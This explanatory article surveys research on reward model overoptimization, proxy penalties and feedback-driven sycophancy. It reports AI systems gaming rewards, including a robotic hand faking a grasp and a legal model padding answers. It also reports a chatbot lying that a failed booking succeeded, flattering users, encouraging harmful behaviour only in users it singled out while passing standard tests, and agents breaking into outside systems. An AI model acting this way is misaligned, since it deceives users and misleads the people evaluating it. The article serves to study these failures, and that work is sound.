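With these values, the answer with the highest proxy score out of 60,000 is worse than the one with the highest proxy score out of ten. In the real experiment, Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the chatbot's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the distance at which the gold score peaked.

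A gold model makes the experiment affordable, but it is a reward model too and may share the proxies' mistakes. The experiment treats the gold model's judgement as correct by definition, so it can't detect answers that fool people. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Its score could match its trainers' approval perfectly even though it hadn't grasped the ball.

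### What later experiments added

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too. Its gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answer to a human-written one. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

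Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the others, so they can at most help the chatbot find the best of those 2M. The best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above average. The possible gain therefore grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence.

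Adding comparisons therefore raises the achievable quality only slowly. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from 2.63 to 3.72, so a thousand times as much data allows a gain only about 41% larger. It also follows that developers should let the chatbot move further from its starting point only as fast as log M grows. Beyond that, the data can't support any further gain, and optimisation may start to do harm.

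Real answers resemble one another, so a reward model can learn something about answers it has never seen. When Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons, it still accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results. But their judge was again a model, this time one with 70 billion parameters.

### Stopping before the peak

If developers could measure the quantity a proxy stands for, they would stop training when that quantity peaked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can stop before it falls without measuring it, provided they know roughly how wrong the proxy is.

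"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" represents each reward as an arrow in the space of possible behaviours, pointing in the direction that raises it fastest. If the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow is zero, the two rewards rank all behaviour in the same order. Training starts by moving along the proxy's arrow, which also raises the true reward if the angle is below 90°. But behaviour has limits. For example, a robot can't spend more than 100% of its time in one place. When training reaches such a limit, it has to turn and move along the limit, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

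Suppose a developer is sure that the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow are at most 30° apart. A step up to 60° from the proxy's arrow is then at most 90° from the true reward's arrow, so it can't lower the true reward. A step at 60° raises the proxy half as fast as a step straight along its arrow, because cos 60° = 0.5. The developer should therefore stop training once the proxy's rise per unit of distance falls below half the maximum. If the arrows could be 60° apart, training would have to stop once the rise fell below 87% of the maximum (cos 30°).

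Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small artificial tasks, such as finding a way across a grid, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how often real systems have the problem. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. This is because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle might fall, even if most of them would still rise.

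The guarantee no longer holds if the developer underestimates the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with expensive expert judgements where available. For a chatbot, this would measure how far the reward model is from the experts' judgements, but the experts could still be wrong about what is good for the user.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can penalise the system for moving away from a policy they already trust, such as the chatbot before reinforcement learning, instead of choosing when to stop training. They commonly measure this movement with the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the penalty had the same effect as early stopping. Training ended nearer the starting point, but the gold score at any given distance was no higher.

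In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out what such a penalty can guarantee. They require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. They consider optimisation to have gone wrong if the new policy earns less true reward than the trusted one.

In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short journeys and use average speed as a proxy, which works well for ordinary driving. But when the cars optimise for average speed, they block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway speeds up, while the drivers stuck behind the self-driving cars don't move at all. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so this problem didn't show up in the correlation for ordinary driving.

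Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance between policies by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence and prove that

True gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where r is the correlation under the trusted policy and both gains are in standard deviations. If r = 0.6, χ² = 1 and the proxy has risen by 0.9, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.17. Suppose training continues until χ² = 4 and the proxy has risen by 1.5. The lower limit is now (1.5 − 1.6)/0.6 = −0.17, so the true reward may have fallen, although the proxy looks better than before.

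The guarantee is harder to obtain when the correlation is weak. At a given distance, the proxy can rise by at most √χ², and a true gain is guaranteed only if the new policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum. That threshold is 80% when r = 0.6 and 95% when r = 0.3, a typical correlation between digital traces and personality.

The choice of distance also matters. If the new chatbot gives some strange answer 1,000 times as often as the old one, each use of it adds about 7 to the KL calculation and about 1,000 to the χ² one. The KL penalty therefore discourages strange answers less, and with heavy-tailed error it may fail altogether. For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues compare the situations that policies lead to as well as their actions. A policy that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as a good one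 but leaves the patient with very different glucose levels.

The table shows the true reward in four of their tests. Each row has its own scale, and higher is better.

| Task | Trusted policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
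| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Either penalty was far better than none. However, the results make both look better than they would be in practice, because they are for each penalty's best-performing strength, which a developer who can't see the true reward would have trouble choosing. For the chatbot, the difference between the penalties is also small compared with the variation between training runs. The "true" reward in that test was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues found a chatbot could also exploit with enough optimisation.

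### The GPT-4o update

None of these remedies helps if the human judgements are misleading. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained of *sycophancy*: the model flattered them and told them what they wanted to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update and admitted in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

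In a second post, *expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, and had changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The company wrote that the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

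User approval can be a useful signal and still lead training to favour flattery if it is weighted too heavily. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while user approval gives them 0 and 1.5. If approval counts half as much as the primary signal, the frank answer scores higher, by 2 to 1.75. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 2.5 to 2.

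OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Besides running automated tests, it had people try each new model in "vibe checks", which it described as a way to catch problems that other tests might miss (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers found the model slightly "off", but the company launched it because a trial with a small number of users had produced good results. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were not an independent check because the update had trained the model to improve the same measure.

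The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer who uses it both to train and to evaluate a model. It shows less clearly how much of the sycophancy came from the clicks, because several things changed at once. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained on the clicks.

### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small chatbot that already had safety training and trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

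In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel. In another task, users wanted support for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them.

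Williams and colleagues designed these simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do so. Even when only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. It gave everyone else appropriate advice, because that earned their approval.

Such behaviour is hard to find in averages. If 2% of users get different treatment, the overall approval rate can change by at most two percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also showed little or no difference between the trained chatbots and the original. Those tests don't contain the cues that set off the harmful answers.

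Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training. The harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but the chatbot's scores on the standard tests improved. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some tasks. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot discouraged people from travelling instead, which was harder to detect.

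Paid annotators have one advantage over users as a source of ratings. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a great deal about themselves in the conversations they go on to rate, so a chatbot can learn to tailor its tricks to them.

### How real people rate flattery and dependence

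Experiments with real people suggest that the simulated users were at least partly realistic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which people used either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also became less willing to repair a conflict with another person. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

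A developer who trained on these ratings would favour the flattering chatbot. It is less certain whether this would harm users, because willingness to repair a conflict is a stated intention and some people who decide not to apologise are right. But a chatbot that flatters everyone encourages those who are wrong just as much.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to examine 1.5 million everyday conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that weren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values. They use "values" in Schwartz's sense of guiding principles, so the true quantity in their study is much closer to personal values than it is in most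 studies of ratings.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages, and users apparently sent them unchanged and came back for the next one. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. This doesn't show that users liked the risky part, because the risk was concentrated in personal matters such as relationships, where people may be more likely to click thumbs-up whatever the chatbot writes. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

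A separate test avoids some of these difficulties by comparing different answers to the same invented prompts. Anthropic's researchers had trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on short-term preferences may be the cause, but they also consider that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else. Handing over a decision need not conflict with a person's values if they have thought about it and want to do it.

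### When approval tracks quality

Approval is most informative when people can see whether an answer worked before they rate it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can paste it in and see within seconds whether it works. The simulated traveller couldn't see that the booking had failed, so their thumbs-up measured only whether the chatbot had sounded successful. OpenAI still regards its thumbs data as "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Such ratings may help developers find broken answers but be a poor way to choose between two answers that both please the user.

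Asking users for their ratings later would sometimes help. A traveller whose booking never existed would give a very different rating at the airport. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Delayed ratings work less well for advice about a quarrel, because someone who never apologised won't find out how the apology would have gone.

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, an October 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu suspects that much of the recent misbehaviour of AI systems comes from training for narrow measures, including user approval. His main example, however, concerns AI agents that broke into outside systems to complete a task, not to please a user. He recommends simpler measures and models built for one field, such as law.

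An experiment in law from the same year suggests that a narrow field and simple measures aren't enough. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on a proxy score based on three features that make an answer look expert to a layperson: citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose throughout training, but on 320 yes-or-no legal questions with known answers, the share the model answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell mainly because most responses no longer gave an answer in the required form. They had grown until they reached the length limit, which cut off the final line, where the "yes" or "no" belonged.

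The proxy here was a formula rather than anyone's approval, and a longer length limit might have fixed many of the answers. But a client who judged the responses by how learned they looked could have misjudged them in the same way. Sahoo and Shenk recommend adding a reward for a correct answer, or at least for giving any answer. Correctness can be rewarded on law exam questions because they have an answer key, but there is no answer key for a user's question about whether to leave their husband.
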